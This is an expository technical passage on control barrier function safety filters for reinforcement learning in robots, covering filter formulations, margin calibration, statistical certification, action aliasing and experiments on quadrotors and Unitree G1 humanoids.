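where $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of $h$ that the machine may lose in one step. If $h$ is non-negative now, it is non-negative after the next step too, and so on for ever. A function qualifies only if some available action meets the condition from every safe state.

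Suppose a robot is 1 metre from a wall and receives a new speed command every 0.1 seconds. Let $h$ be the distance to the wall and $\eta=0.2$. The robot may move at most 0.2 metres closer in this step, so its speed limit is 2 metres per second. If the policy requests 5 metres per second, the filter reduces the speed to 2. A request for 1.5 passes unchanged. One step later, the robot is at least 0.8 metres away and the limit is at least 1.6 metres per second. The limit keeps falling as the robot approaches the wall, so the robot slows down gradually and never touches it.

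The general filter solves

$$u^\star=\arg\min_{u}\;\lVert u-u_{\text{proposed}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(f(x,u))\;\ge\;(1-\eta)\,h(x)+\rho$$

within the limits of the motors. If the predicted value of $h$ depends linearly on the action, this is a *quadratic program*, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. The number $\rho$ is the margin for model error. With $\rho=0.05$ metres, the robot may lose only 0.15 metres in the step, so the request for 5 metres per second becomes 1.5. The robot then keeps 80 per cent of its distance even if the model overestimates the next distance by 0.05 metres. In return, a robot with a perfect model stops 0.25 metres short of the wall, because there the permitted loss of 20 per cent is no larger than the margin.

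In continuous time the condition becomes $\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces it to a 1940s theorem by Nagumo, which requires only that $h$ does not fall at the boundary of the set. Some later versions did not let $h$ fall anywhere, which would have prevented the robot from moving closer to the wall. The modern condition allows the robot to do so, and has the further practical advantage of applying outside the safe set. If an error puts the robot 0.1 metres over a line on the floor, the filter with $\eta=0.2$ and no margin requires it to be at most 0.08 metres over the line after the next step.

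The robot in the example can change its speed instantly. For a machine that needs room to brake, such as a car, distance alone is not a valid barrier function. A common remedy is a *composite* barrier that includes speed. For wheeled robots, Kushwaha and Biron use $h=D-0.5\,v$, where $D$ is the distance in metres and $v$ the speed of approach in metres per second. When $D$ is 1 metre and $v$ is 3 metres per second, $h$ is −0.5. As long as $h$ is non-negative, $v$ is at most $2D$, so the approach speed must fall to zero as the distance does.

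Lin and Xu (2026) point out in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* that the smallest change to an action is not always the best one for the task. Suppose a policy proposes a command of 1 for each of two motors, and safety requires the sum to be at most 1. The nearest safe commands are 0.5 and 0.5. If the task is four times as sensitive to squared changes in the first command as in the second, 0.8 and 0.2 are better. The filter finds these commands by giving squared changes in the first command four times the weight. This weighting doesn't change the safety condition, so the guarantee stays the same. Lin and Xu learn the weights from data and report better tracking on a simulated quadrotor.

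### An early combination with reinforcement learning

In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) put a barrier filter around a policy that was still learning. They start with a rough model of the machine and fit a Gaussian process to what it leaves out. The filter's safety margin is proportional to the Gaussian process's standard deviation, so it shrinks as data accumulates.

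Sometimes no action within the motors' limits meets the barrier condition. The quadratic program therefore includes a *slack* variable $\epsilon$, the amount by which the action may miss the condition, with a penalty so large that the program uses slack only when necessary. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the slack is zero throughout the safe set and the error bounds hold, the machine stays in the set. If the slack never exceeds $\epsilon_{\max}$, the machine stays in the larger set where $h\ge-\epsilon_{\max}/\eta$. With $\eta=0.2$, a slack of 1 centimetre per step can let the machine end up as much as 5 centimetres beyond the limit. The guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$, and Cheng and colleagues equate two standard deviations with 95 per cent confidence. As in the pendulum experiment by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the 95 per cent applies to each prediction, not to a whole run.

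The filter also affects learning. If the policy outputs an action that would hit an obstacle and the filter steers around it, an ordinary algorithm still adjusts the policy's action, even though the machine never took it. Cheng and colleagues train a second network to reproduce the filter's past corrections and add its output to the policy's, so the next update starts from what the machine actually did.

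In one test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the rough model overestimated its mass and length by 40 per cent. Two standard algorithms never left this range during training with the filter, but both went far outside it without the filter. In another test, the program drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep 2 metres from its neighbours. Almost all the unfiltered trials had collisions. None of the filtered ones broke the limit, even though one algorithm never learned to drive well.

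Cheng and colleagues assume they are given a valid barrier function, and acknowledge that finding one is difficult. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami instead learn both the model and the barrier function, using a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. They bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps, and have tested the method only in simulation.

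### A linear model of a nonlinear machine

The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so Cheng and colleagues used only the latest 1,000 or so. Kushwaha and Biron wanted to use tens of thousands, so they chose a *Koopman model*, which describes a nonlinear machine with linear equations by adding extra variables.

Consider a system with two state variables, in which $x_1$ becomes $0.9\,x_1$ at each step and $x_2$ becomes $0.5\,x_2+x_1^2$. The square makes it nonlinear. Now add a third variable, $y=x_1^2$. It becomes $0.81\,y$ at each step, and $x_2$ becomes $0.5\,x_2+y$, so all three equations are linear. For most real machines no finite list of extra variables works exactly, but a long list may come close. Kushwaha and Biron write

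$$z_{k+1}=A\,z_k+B\,u_k+r_k,$$

where $z$ contains the original state variables and the extra ones, and $r$ is the remaining error. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane ("2D"), they add 64 bump-shaped functions, each of which peaks at a different state. For one moving in all directions ("3D"), they add 256. Linear regression then gives the matrices $A$ and $B$.

A limit on altitude or tilt is linear in $z$, because $z$ still contains the original variables. Each limit therefore becomes one linear condition on the action, which Kushwaha and Biron call a *barrier row*. Each task's filter has one to eight rows and runs in under 0.2 milliseconds per step on one processor core.

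To choose the margin, the researchers set aside a fifth of the recorded episodes, computed how far the model's error shifted each barrier function, and took the value that covered 95 per cent of these shifts. If the error at a step is within the margin and the slack is zero, the barrier condition provably holds for that step. The guarantee therefore depends on how often the errors stay within the margin when the filter is in use.

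### Why a 95 per cent margin covered 3 per cent

The recordings came from a policy that already controlled the machine well, with small random changes to its actions. The margin worked for that policy but often failed for policies later trained with the filter. The table shows the percentage of errors within the margin for the median and worst of these later policies. The first column uses the original recordings, with random changes of 0.02 to 0.05, and the second uses new recordings with random changes of 0.3.

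| Task | Small random changes: median / worst | Large random changes: median / worst |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor 2D, hovering | 72 / 3 | 96 / 18 |
| Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 54 / 18 | 88 / 39 |
| Quadrotor 3D, hovering | 80 / 10 | 96 / 85 |
| Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 31 / 15 | 93 / 78 |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 23 / 7 | 64 / 29 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 18 / 0 | 53 / 2 |

The cause is a known problem with fitting a model to data recorded while a controller is running the machine. Suppose the true rule is $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$ and the recording policy always applies $u_k=-0.5\,x_k$. Every recorded step has $x_{k+1}=0.5\,x_k$. The true rule fits this data perfectly, but so do $x_{k+1}=0.5\,x_k$, in which the motor has no effect, and $x_{k+1}=1.5\,x_k+2u_k$, in which it has twice its real effect. Testing on held-out episodes from the same policy cannot reveal the mistake, because all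 three models make the same predictions until a new policy applies a different action.

In one quadrotor model, the estimated effects of the motors were wrong by +37, +352, +92 and −238 per cent. The last figure means the model had the direction of the effect wrong, so a correction based on it could make the quadrotor less safe. Larger margins could not solve this because they left the motors with too little power to meet the condition. The ratio of available correction to margin fell to 0.71 and 1.9, and Kushwaha and Biron treat values below 2 as a warning.

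Kushwaha and Biron fixed this by varying the actions more while recording, which lets the regression separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state. Large variations also occasionally caused wild flights. In one, the yaw angle passed 180 degrees and the recorded value jumped by 6.15 radians, which distorted the whole model until they made the program treat angles as positions on a circle. With both changes, median coverage on the quadrotors rose to between 88 and 96 per cent. Two further sets of recordings gave similar medians, but some policies still had poor coverage, mostly extreme ones that pushed the motors to their limits.

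Coverage for the two running robots stayed low, probably because the extra variables do not capture what happens when a foot hits the ground. For these robots, the program adjusts the margin during training. Each error outside the margin raises it 19 times as much as an error inside lowers it, so it settles where about one error in 20 falls outside. Replacing this with a fixed margin raised the share of steps over the speed limit from 2.4 to 31.9 per cent on Walker and from 0 to 72.3 per cent on HalfCheetah. An adaptive margin controls only the long-run share of errors that fall outside it and gives no guarantee for a particular episode.

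### Certifying a finished controller with fresh episodes

Calibrating the margin is circular because the margin affects how the policy behaves, and the policy's behaviour determines which errors the margin has to cover. Kushwaha and Biron avoid this problem by testing the finished controller, with the policy, filter and margin all fixed. They choose an acceptable risk, here 5 per cent of episodes, and a required confidence, here 95 per cent. They then run 300 new episodes, and the controller passes if at most 8 are unsafe. If the true risk were above 5 per cent, the controller would pass less than 5 per cent of the time.

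They repeat the test with different margins, multiplying the original by 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0 in that order, with 300 new episodes each time. The procedure stops at the first failure and certifies the last margin that passed. Testing several margins usually raises the chance that one that is too risky passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this because the procedure can certify a margin that is too risky only if the first such margin in the list passes, which has a probability of at most 5 per cent.

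The proof requires independent episodes but makes no assumption about the model's accuracy, so it can certify a controller even if the margin calculation was wrong. The certificate no longer holds if the policy changes, and it applies only to the starting states and conditions used in the test.

Testing alone can support only modest safety claims. Even if all 300 episodes are safe, they show with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk of failure is below about 1 per cent per episode. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take 3 million safe ten-second episodes, which is almost a year of continuous flight.

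Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 were certified. In 200 further episodes each, the worst of these had 4 per cent unsafe episodes, below the 5 per cent limit. Testing a sequence of margins helped most on the running robots, where it certified all 20 policies, while a single test at the original margin would have certified 6. However, those robots lost most of their reward at the margins that passed. On most quadrotor tasks, policies were so rarely near a limit that removing the margin made no difference, whereas HalfCheetah ran close to its speed limit on 99 per cent of steps.

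Testing the largest margin first can also cause a good controller to fail certification. With $\eta=0.2$ and a margin of 0.25 metres, a robot midway between two walls, 1 metre from each, would have to move 5 centimetres away from both at once, which is impossible. All ten CartPole policies trained with PPO failed at the largest margin for a similar reason, so the procedure stopped before testing the smaller ones. Testing the margins in a different order on new episodes certified all ten, but running two procedures doubles the limit on the chance of a wrong certificate to 10 per cent.

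Kushwaha and Biron also tested 120 policies trained with methods that don't use a filter. Of these, 78 received a certificate on their own, and 114 did when the filter was added. This is good evidence that the filter improves safety for policies trained without it.

### When many proposals become one action

When the robot is 1 metre from the wall, the filter reduces requests for 3, 5 and 10 metres per second to 2. The robot moves the same distance and earns the same reward in each case, so experience gives it no reason to prefer 3 to 10. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

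Aliasing is a problem for *actor-critic* algorithms, which train two networks. The critic estimates the long-term reward of each action, and the actor (the policy) shifts towards actions with higher estimates. If the critic gives the same estimate to every speed above 2, a policy that proposes 5 has no slope to follow back to a safe speed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the best safe performance that a policy can reach, but aliasing can still stop the training program from finding a policy that reaches it.

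Markgraf and colleagues compare two places for the filter. The training program can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the critic learns the value of the policy's proposals, or as the last layer of the policy, and compute gradients through it. Both arrangements have the same best achievable performance, but aliasing affects them differently. When the filter is part of the policy, raising the proposal from 5 to 5.1 does not change the executed speed, so the gradient is exactly zero. When the filter is part of the environment, the gradient comes from the critic. A perfect critic would also give a gradient of zero, but small errors in a real critic can make the gradient large enough for learning to continue.

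In experiments with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, placing the filter in the environment and placing it inside the policy worked about equally well on a pendulum. Placing it in the environment was clearly better on a quadrotor and on a navigation task, where several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge. With the best remedies, the filter inside the policy matched or beat the one in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. The placement makes no difference for algorithms whose critic estimates only the value of states, such as A2C, because the updates are identical.

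Kushwaha and Biron made the filter part of the environment, but 4 of 10 CartPole runs still never learned. Those four runs ended with rewards between 8 and 32, against about 136 for the others. In one of them, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the possible proposed actions to a single action, and the critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range of proposals, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run.

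The remedy was a *correction penalty* from *Safety Filtering While Training*, which subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the size of the filter's correction:

$$w\,\Big(\frac{u_{\text{proposed}}-u_{\text{executed}}}{\Delta}\Big)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is half the range of possible actions. With $w=0.3$ and speeds from −10 to 10 metres per second, requests for 3, 5 and 10 cost 0.003, 0.027 and 0.192. The slope leads back towards 2. All four stalled runs recovered, with rewards between 134 and 137 and no violations, and the healthy runs were unaffected. A weight of 1 was too high for one run, which recovered only partly. According to Markgraf and colleagues, *Safety Filtering While Training* had already shown in tests with a real quadrotor that penalties proportional to the correction work better than constant ones or none.

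The critic must also be trained on the actions the policy proposes. Some implementations train it on the executed actions instead, so the policy relies on estimates for actions on which the critic was never trained. When Kushwaha and Biron tried this, one of five CartPole tracking runs stalled despite the penalty and broke a limit in 92 per cent of its test episodes. Training was also about six times slower, because every training target required solving an extra quadratic program.

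### Safe on the limits in the filter

Kushwaha and Biron tested the complete method on ten simulated tasks. The table gives results on eight of them for the soft actor-critic algorithm (SAC) with the filter, without it, and with a Lagrange multiplier instead. Each cell gives the reward, the percentage of episodes that broke a limit for which the filter has a barrier row, and the percentage of steps that broke any limit. The running robots have only one limit, so their cells omit the middle figure. All figures are averages over five training runs with 50 test episodes each.

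| Task | SAC with filter | SAC | SAC with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 136 / 0 / 0 | 137 / 32 / 1.5 | 136 / 3.6 / 0.1 |
| CartPole, tracking | 136 / 0 / 0 | 141 / 58 / 5.3 | 137 / 9.6 / 0.3 |
| Quadrotor 2D, hovering | 218 / 0 / 0 | 218 / 0 / 0 | 218 / 0 / 0 |
| Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 214 / 0 / 0 | 220 / 39 / 6.3 | 217 / 0.8 / 0 |
| Quadrotor 3D, hovering | 223 / 0 / 6.3 | 222 / 2.8 / 7.0 | 218 / 0 / 0 |
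| Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 213 / 0 / 12.6 | 212 / 2.0 / 12.2 | 204 / 0 / 0 |
| Walker | 2,540 / – / 2.4 | 4,347 / – / 87.9 | 2,835 / – / 1.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,710 / – / 0 | 10,194 / – / 98.1 | 2,681 / – / 0 |

On the first six tasks, the filtered policy never broke a limit that had a barrier row, but on the 3D quadrotor it broke other limits about as often as the unfiltered policy did. The filter for tracking had rows only for the altitude floor, not for speed, tilt or rotation. The multiplier policy was trained with a cost that included every limit, and it broke none of them on the 3D quadrotor, at a slightly lower reward. Adding rows for yaw and pitch reduced violations in 3D tracking from 12.6 to 8.1 per cent of steps, but also reduced the reward from 213 to 200. A row for forward speed did not work, and 21 per cent of episodes broke a limit that the filter was supposed to enforce.

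The filter also acts during training. On 2D tracking, it allowed 5.7 violations per 1,000 training steps, against 24.5 with the multiplier and 13.8 with a fixed penalty. Fixed penalties were also hard to set. With a tenth of the standard penalty, 26 and 56 per cent of episodes were unsafe on the two CartPole tasks, while with ten times the standard penalty, the reward on the quadrotor tasks fell by 44 to 61 per cent. The filtered method used one correction penalty for all tasks, but Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that they instead tuned the barrier rows and margins for each task.

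### Too little power, or too little time

The two remaining tasks involve a small wheeled robot that must stay inside straight boundaries, and the filter has rows for every boundary. On Point Circle 2, the filtered SAC policy was safe in every episode and received a certificate with no margin. On Point Run 0, it left the permitted area in 26 per cent of episodes, compared with 67 per cent for unfiltered SAC, and none of its five training runs received a certificate.

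The robot on Point Run 0 may have to turn before it can drive away from a boundary, which takes several steps, but a barrier filter checks only one step ahead. By the time the condition fails, no single action can restore it. A larger margin does not help, and Kushwaha and Biron conclude that the filter would have to check further ahead. Before training, they had calculated the ratio of the correction the motors could make in one step to the margin. It was 0.91 on Point Run 0 and 1.38 on Point Circle 2. This check ranked the two tasks correctly, but both ratios are below the warning level of 2, so it also gave a warning for Point Circle 2, where the filter worked.

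Lack of motor power caused a more serious failure. The 3D quadrotor's thrust can vary by only 10 per cent around the value needed to hover. If the aircraft falls at 1 metre per second, full thrust stops it within 0.51 metres. If it is 5 per cent heavier than expected, half of the spare thrust carries the extra weight, and stopping takes 1.07 metres. In the tests with the heavier quadrotor, the filtered policy, unfiltered SAC and SAC with a multiplier went below the altitude floor in every episode. SAC with a fixed penalty failed in 65 per cent of hovering episodes and 73 per cent of tracking episodes.

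To test whether the learned model caused the failures, Kushwaha and Biron replaced it with the simulator's equations for the standard quadrotor, whose prediction errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. The heavier quadrotor still failed every time. The more accurate model made a clear difference in only one case, hovering with a quadrotor 5 per cent lighter than expected, where the share of unsafe episodes fell from 26 to 4 per cent. The filter worked better under a constant downward force of 3 per cent of the weight, with no violations of the protected limits. Without the filter, SAC was unsafe in 18 per cent of 3D hovering episodes and 69 per cent of tracking episodes.

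### What the first versions got wrong

Kushwaha and Biron had reported stronger results in two earlier versions of the study. They claimed that the filter reduced violations in quadrotor tracking by 96.8 per cent and eliminated them on CartPole, and that the size of the margin predicted how well a filter would work. They withdrew these claims after auditing the work and repeating all of it.

Part of the problem was in the benchmark, Safe-Control-Gym, which silently replaced the chosen starting positions with its own. As a result, about a third of 2D quadrotor episodes and two thirds of 3D episodes began outside the tilt limit. The path for the 3D quadrotor also required it to exceed its speed limit on 41 per cent of steps. A filter cannot prevent violations that the task imposes, so the violation rates were a poor measure of the filter's performance. In the corrected evaluation on CartPole,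 the earlier method with PPO broke a limit on about 14 per cent of steps.

The claim about margins failed because the same margin covered anything from 0.3 to 95 per cent of errors, depending on the policy. The earlier safety theorems had a related flaw. They assumed that errors in use would have the same distribution as errors in the calibration data, but training changes the policy and therefore the errors. Kushwaha and Biron replaced those theorems with the certification on fresh episodes.

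## A humanoid robot trained behind a barrier filter

In 2025, a group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) published CBF-RL, a method that uses a barrier filter to train a policy in simulation and then removes it, whereas Kushwaha and Biron kept their filter running after training. The group tested the method on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 metres tall, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter checking its actions. In the group's simulations, however, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent.

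### A filter that needs no optimisation

The group trained 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, and solving a quadratic program for each of them at every step would take too long. CBF-RL therefore applies the barrier condition to a simplified model, a point with position $x$ and velocity $v$. With a single barrier function $h$ there is only one linear condition, and the nearest safe velocity has a closed formula:

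$$v_{\text{safe}}=v+\frac{\max\big(0,\,-\alpha h-\nabla h\cdot v\big)}{\lVert\nabla h\rVert^{2}}\,\nabla h.$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ points in the direction in which safety increases fastest, and $\alpha$ is a constant that limits how fast $h$ may fall. Suppose a pillar stands 0.5 metres straight ahead, $h$ is the distance to it, and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The robot may then approach the pillar at up to 0.5 metres per second. If the policy proposes moving at 0.8 metres per second forwards and 0.3 sideways, the formula reduces the forward speed to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

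The second part of CBF-RL is a barrier term in the reward:

$$r_{\text{barrier}}=\min\big(\nabla h\cdot v+\alpha h,\;0\big)+e^{-\lVert v-v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^{2}/\sigma^{2}}-1.$$

The first part penalises a proposal for breaking the barrier condition, and the rest penalises it for differing from the filtered velocity. In the example, with $\sigma=0.5$, each comes to −0.3. The group's navigation test multiplied the sum by 100, so the penalty for this proposal would be 60 points, while progress towards the goal could add at most 20 in a step.

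### From continuous time to discrete steps

The formula uses the continuous-time barrier condition, which concerns the rate of change of $h$ at one instant, but a simulator moves in steps. The Caltech group prove that the formula can still be used in a step-by-step simulation. A Taylor expansion shows what this depends on. If the point moves by exactly $v\,\Delta t$ in each step, $\alpha\,\Delta t$ is at most 1, and $L$ bounds the curvature of $h$, then

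$$h(x_{k+1})\;\ge\;(1-\alpha\,\Delta t)\,h(x_k)-\tfrac12 L\,\lVert v_k\rVert^{2}\Delta t^{2}.$$

This is the discrete barrier condition with an error proportional to the square of the time step. With $L=1$ per metre, a speed of 1 metre per second and steps of 0.02 seconds, the error is 0.2 millimetres per step. If $\alpha$ is 1, the accumulated violation is at most 1 centimetre.

For a single round pillar there is no error, because moving in a straight line never brings the robot closer than the linear formula predicts. With several pillars, the filter considers only the nearest one, so at the same speed and step length, a robot squeezed between two pillars could move up to 2 centimetres into the second before the next correction.

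The result applies to the simplified model. A walking robot doesn't change velocity instantly, and it can fall over.

### Filter, reward, both or neither

The group measured how much each part contributed on a navigation task in which a point-like agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained four kinds of policy and tested them in 1,000 random layouts.

| Barrier reward | Filter in training | Filter in operation | Goal reached, % |
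|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 51.4 |
| yes | no | no | 91.9 |
| no | yes | no | 38.7 |
| no | yes | yes | 98.8 |
| yes | yes | no | 92.7 |
| yes | yes | yes | 99.0 |

When run without the filter, a policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one. The filter had corrected its unsafe actions throughout training, so training did little to discourage them. The barrier reward does discourage them, and it accounts for almost all of the policy's success without the filter. Training with both the filter and the reward, instead of the reward alone, raised success from 91.9 to 92.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance in 1,000 layouts.

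The training filter had two clearer benefits. Policies trained with it learned quickly and stayed safe during training, and they coped better with random disturbances to the motion. Under these disturbances, without a filter running, the success rate was 91.7 per cent for the combined method and 87.6 per cent for the reward alone. With the filter still running, the combined method stayed at 99.0 per cent.

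### Obstacles and stairs

For the G1, the group trained a network that sets the target positions of 12 leg joints 50 times a second. The barrier function for obstacles is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, with both treated as cylinders. For stairs, it is the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the riser of the next step, so that the robot does not catch its toe.

On the real robot, a depth camera located the obstacles. When the operator's velocity command would have caused a collision, the robot changed its velocity and avoided the obstacle. It then climbed wooden-pallet stairs with 14-centimetre risers, using only its joint and body sensors. Indoors, it went up and down 30-centimetre steps, where it clipped its foot and stumbled when running a policy trained without the barrier. Outdoors, it climbed two kinds of concrete stairs, with risers of 14 and 15 centimetres.

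The group demonstrate that the policy transfers from simulation to a real robot, but they do not report the number of trials or the success rate for these tests. Even ten successes in a row would leave a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of 26 per cent on the failure rate.

### What remains when the filter is removed

After training, no part of the controller enforces the barrier condition, so the proof about the filter no longer applies. The remaining evidence is statistical. In the navigation test, the failure rate was 73 in 1,000 without the filter and 10 in 1,000 with it.

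The group removed the filter mainly because a real robot has only noisy estimates of its state, which makes an explicit filter hard to use. A policy trained on noisy observations can learn to respond safely to them. They also argue that a filter makes behaviour too conservative when the policy was trained without it. This second argument supports training with the filter, but not removing it afterwards.

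Several of the same researchers had already run a filter on a G1. In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) placed a filter above the walking policy to adjust its velocity command 100 times a second, using the robot's own sensors. To account for the mismatch between the simplified model and the real robot, they recorded about six minutes of walking and trained a network to predict the distribution of the tracking error. The filter then requires the *expected* value of $h$ after the next step to be high enough, with a margin that grows with the predicted variance. In tests with fixed obstacles, the robot either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal with an ordinary barrier filter, but got past with the new one. Yang and colleagues point out that adding or changing a constraint in a trained policy requires retraining, whereas an operator can change a filter's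 constraints at any time.

Their guarantee limits the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps, given bounds on the variance of $h$ and on how far $h$ can fall below its expected value. The guarantee weakens quickly over time. Their simulations use $K=10$, which covers a tenth of a second at 100 commands per second. A minute contains 600 such intervals, so limiting the risk to 1 per cent per minute would require a limit of about 1 in 60,000 per interval.

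Noisy perception can also weaken a policy that has no filter. In *PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026), a G1 learns to dodge balls with barrier guidance during training. The most detailed barrier gave the best results when the policy had the ball's exact state, but performance fell when the policy had only a fixed camera and the barrier was used only in training. Performance recovered when the camera tracked the ball, or when a filter with access to the ball's true state ran during operation. A real robot doesn't have access to that state, so this filter is not a practical remedy, but the result indicates that training does not remove the need for good perception. The real robot, trained with a simpler barrier and run without a filter, dodged 95 per cent of throws.

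### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a policy need not give up any performance when the filter stays on, provided the filter is *perfect*. Let $\Omega$ be the largest control invariant set that contains no failure, and call an action safe if it is certain to keep the system in $\Omega$. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, every episode starts in $\Omega$, rewards are bounded, and neither the system nor the filter changes over time.

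The argument has four steps:

1. Whatever the policy proposes, the machine receives a safe action. No policy behind the filter can therefore earn more than the best safe policy.
2. The filter leaves safe actions alone. If the policy proposes exactly what the best safe policy would do, the machine does it and earns the same reward.
3. The best performance behind the filter therefore equals the best safe performance, from every state in $\Omega$.
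4. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best performance behind the filter, the policy and filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

The formal proof compares the best choice at a single step. If $\phi(x,u)$ is the filtered action, $V$ the value of future states and $x'$ the next state, then

$$\sup_{\text{all }u}\big\{r(x,\phi(x,u))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}=\sup_{\text{safe }u}\big\{r(x,u)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\},$$

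because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Discounting ensures that an equation of this kind has only one solution for $V$, so the two problems have the same optimal values.

The second step fails if the filter is over-cautious. Suppose a robot 0.5 metres wide can earn 10 points by reaching its goal through a doorway 1 metre wide, or 7 by taking a longer route. The doorway leaves 0.25 metres on each side of the robot. If the filter requires 0.3 metres, it blocks the doorway, and the robot can earn at most 7 points, however long it trains. If there is no other route, the robot never reaches the goal. The first step still holds, so the robot remains safe.

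The barrier filter in CBF-RL is also over-cautious in this sense. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the filter makes an agent that starts 1 metre from a wall take at least 2.3 seconds to come within 0.1 metres of it. Moving at a steady 1 metre per second would take 0.9 seconds and would still be safe in the simplified model, where the agent can stop instantly. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that training behind this filter reaches the best safe performance.

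The theorem also does not justify removing a filter after training. Because of action aliasing, an unsafe proposal can be optimal while the filter corrects it, but cause an accident once the filter is removed. The theorem does not cover how long training takes either, and aliasing can slow or stop training.

The experiments used a simulated car on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs per method. One filter simulated a learned backup manoeuvre before allowing each action, and had no violations in any run. The other used a neural network to estimate whether the state was safe, and had some violations, though fewer than unfiltered training or CPO. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one. These learned filters only approximate a perfect one, so the results are consistent with the theorem but are not a test of its exact claim.

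### Quadrotors trained with the filter

*Safety Filtering While Training* measures the effects on a quadrotor with a predictive safety filter. The task is to fly a figure of eight in 5 seconds, but the position limits are 5 per cent smaller than the path, so perfect tracking would break them. The experimenters made up to three changes to ordinary PPO training: filtering the actions, penalising the filter's corrections, and starting each episode from a state in which the filter can find a safe plan. They trained each version five times and tested every policy from 100 starting points with the filter on. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, in *Improving Safety Filter Integration for Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, give the results for each combination, including these:

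| Changes to training | Reward in tests (maximum 250) | Training steps that broke a limit, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200.2 | 82.8 |
| Correction penalty | 210.0 | 71.6 |
| Safe starts | 213.3 | 73.3 |
| Filtered actions | 206.1 | 8.3 |
| Filtered actions and safe starts | 211.3 | 0.23 |
| All three | 214.1 | 0.22 |

Filtering accounts for most of the reduction in violations. The few that remain occur because the filter's limits are soft, which ensures that it always has a solution. The effect on reward is less clear. Safe starts alone did almost as well as all three changes together, and the differences are no larger than the typical spread of 13 to 17 points within each version. Training with all three changes needed only 40% as many steps to exceed a reward of 200, but each step took five times as long, so it used about twice the computing time.

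The experimenters then removed the filter. The filtered policies in the next table had all three changes, with different weights on the correction penalty.

| Training | Reward with filter | Reward without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filtered, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filtered, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filtered, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filtered, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

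As in CBF-RL, a policy can perform its task without the filter if training penalises it enough for relying on one. Every version still broke the safety limits once the filter was off, though less often at higher penalty weights, so the paper warns against removing the filter.

In the hardware tests, a small Crazyflie quadrotor flew a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds, five times for each policy, with the filter on. The policy trained with all three changes scored 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 264 for ordinary training and 312 for ordinary training with a penalty for breaking limits. A simple penalty could therefore provide most of the gain on hardware. During training in simulation, however, the penalised policy broke a limit on 14.3 per cent of steps, compared with 6.3 per cent for the filtered one. The filter's proof requires a bound on every model error, but the experimenters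 set the bound at 0.052 to exclude outliers and the largest measured error was 0.127, so the formal guarantee did not cover these flights.

Changing the filter can also help. A filter that corrects only the current action may let a policy push repeatedly against a limit, which makes the quadrotor oscillate. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had the filter minimise its corrections over the next ten steps instead. On real quadrotors, this reduced the rate of change of the commands by 80 per cent, and the quadrotors stayed within the limits.

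### Humanoids that keep the filter

More recent work on the G1 has kept a filter in operation. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026), a learned filter running on an external graphics processor uses camera and laser-scanner data to correct the robot's velocity commands. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) filters the commands to all 29 joints. One network learns to predict how far any part of the robot will enter a protected area, such as the space around a person, if the robot takes the present action and then acts as safely as it can. A second network learns to make the smallest correction that keeps this prediction below zero or, if no action can do that, to choose the action with the least predicted harm. The task policy trains with this filter in place and receives no safety penalty.

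In 4,096 simulated walks near protected areas, the unfiltered policy was safe 80.4 per cent of the time. The learned filter raised this to 99.95 per cent, with two unsafe walks, and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered reward. A barrier filter based on a simplified model had 12 unsafe walks and almost the same reward at the setting that best combined speed and safety. When the experimenters pushed the simulated robot at the start, the learned filter was safe in 85.5 per cent of episodes and the best barrier filter in 84.5 per cent, a difference too small to show which is safer. The learned controller often let the robot fall, but away from the protected area.

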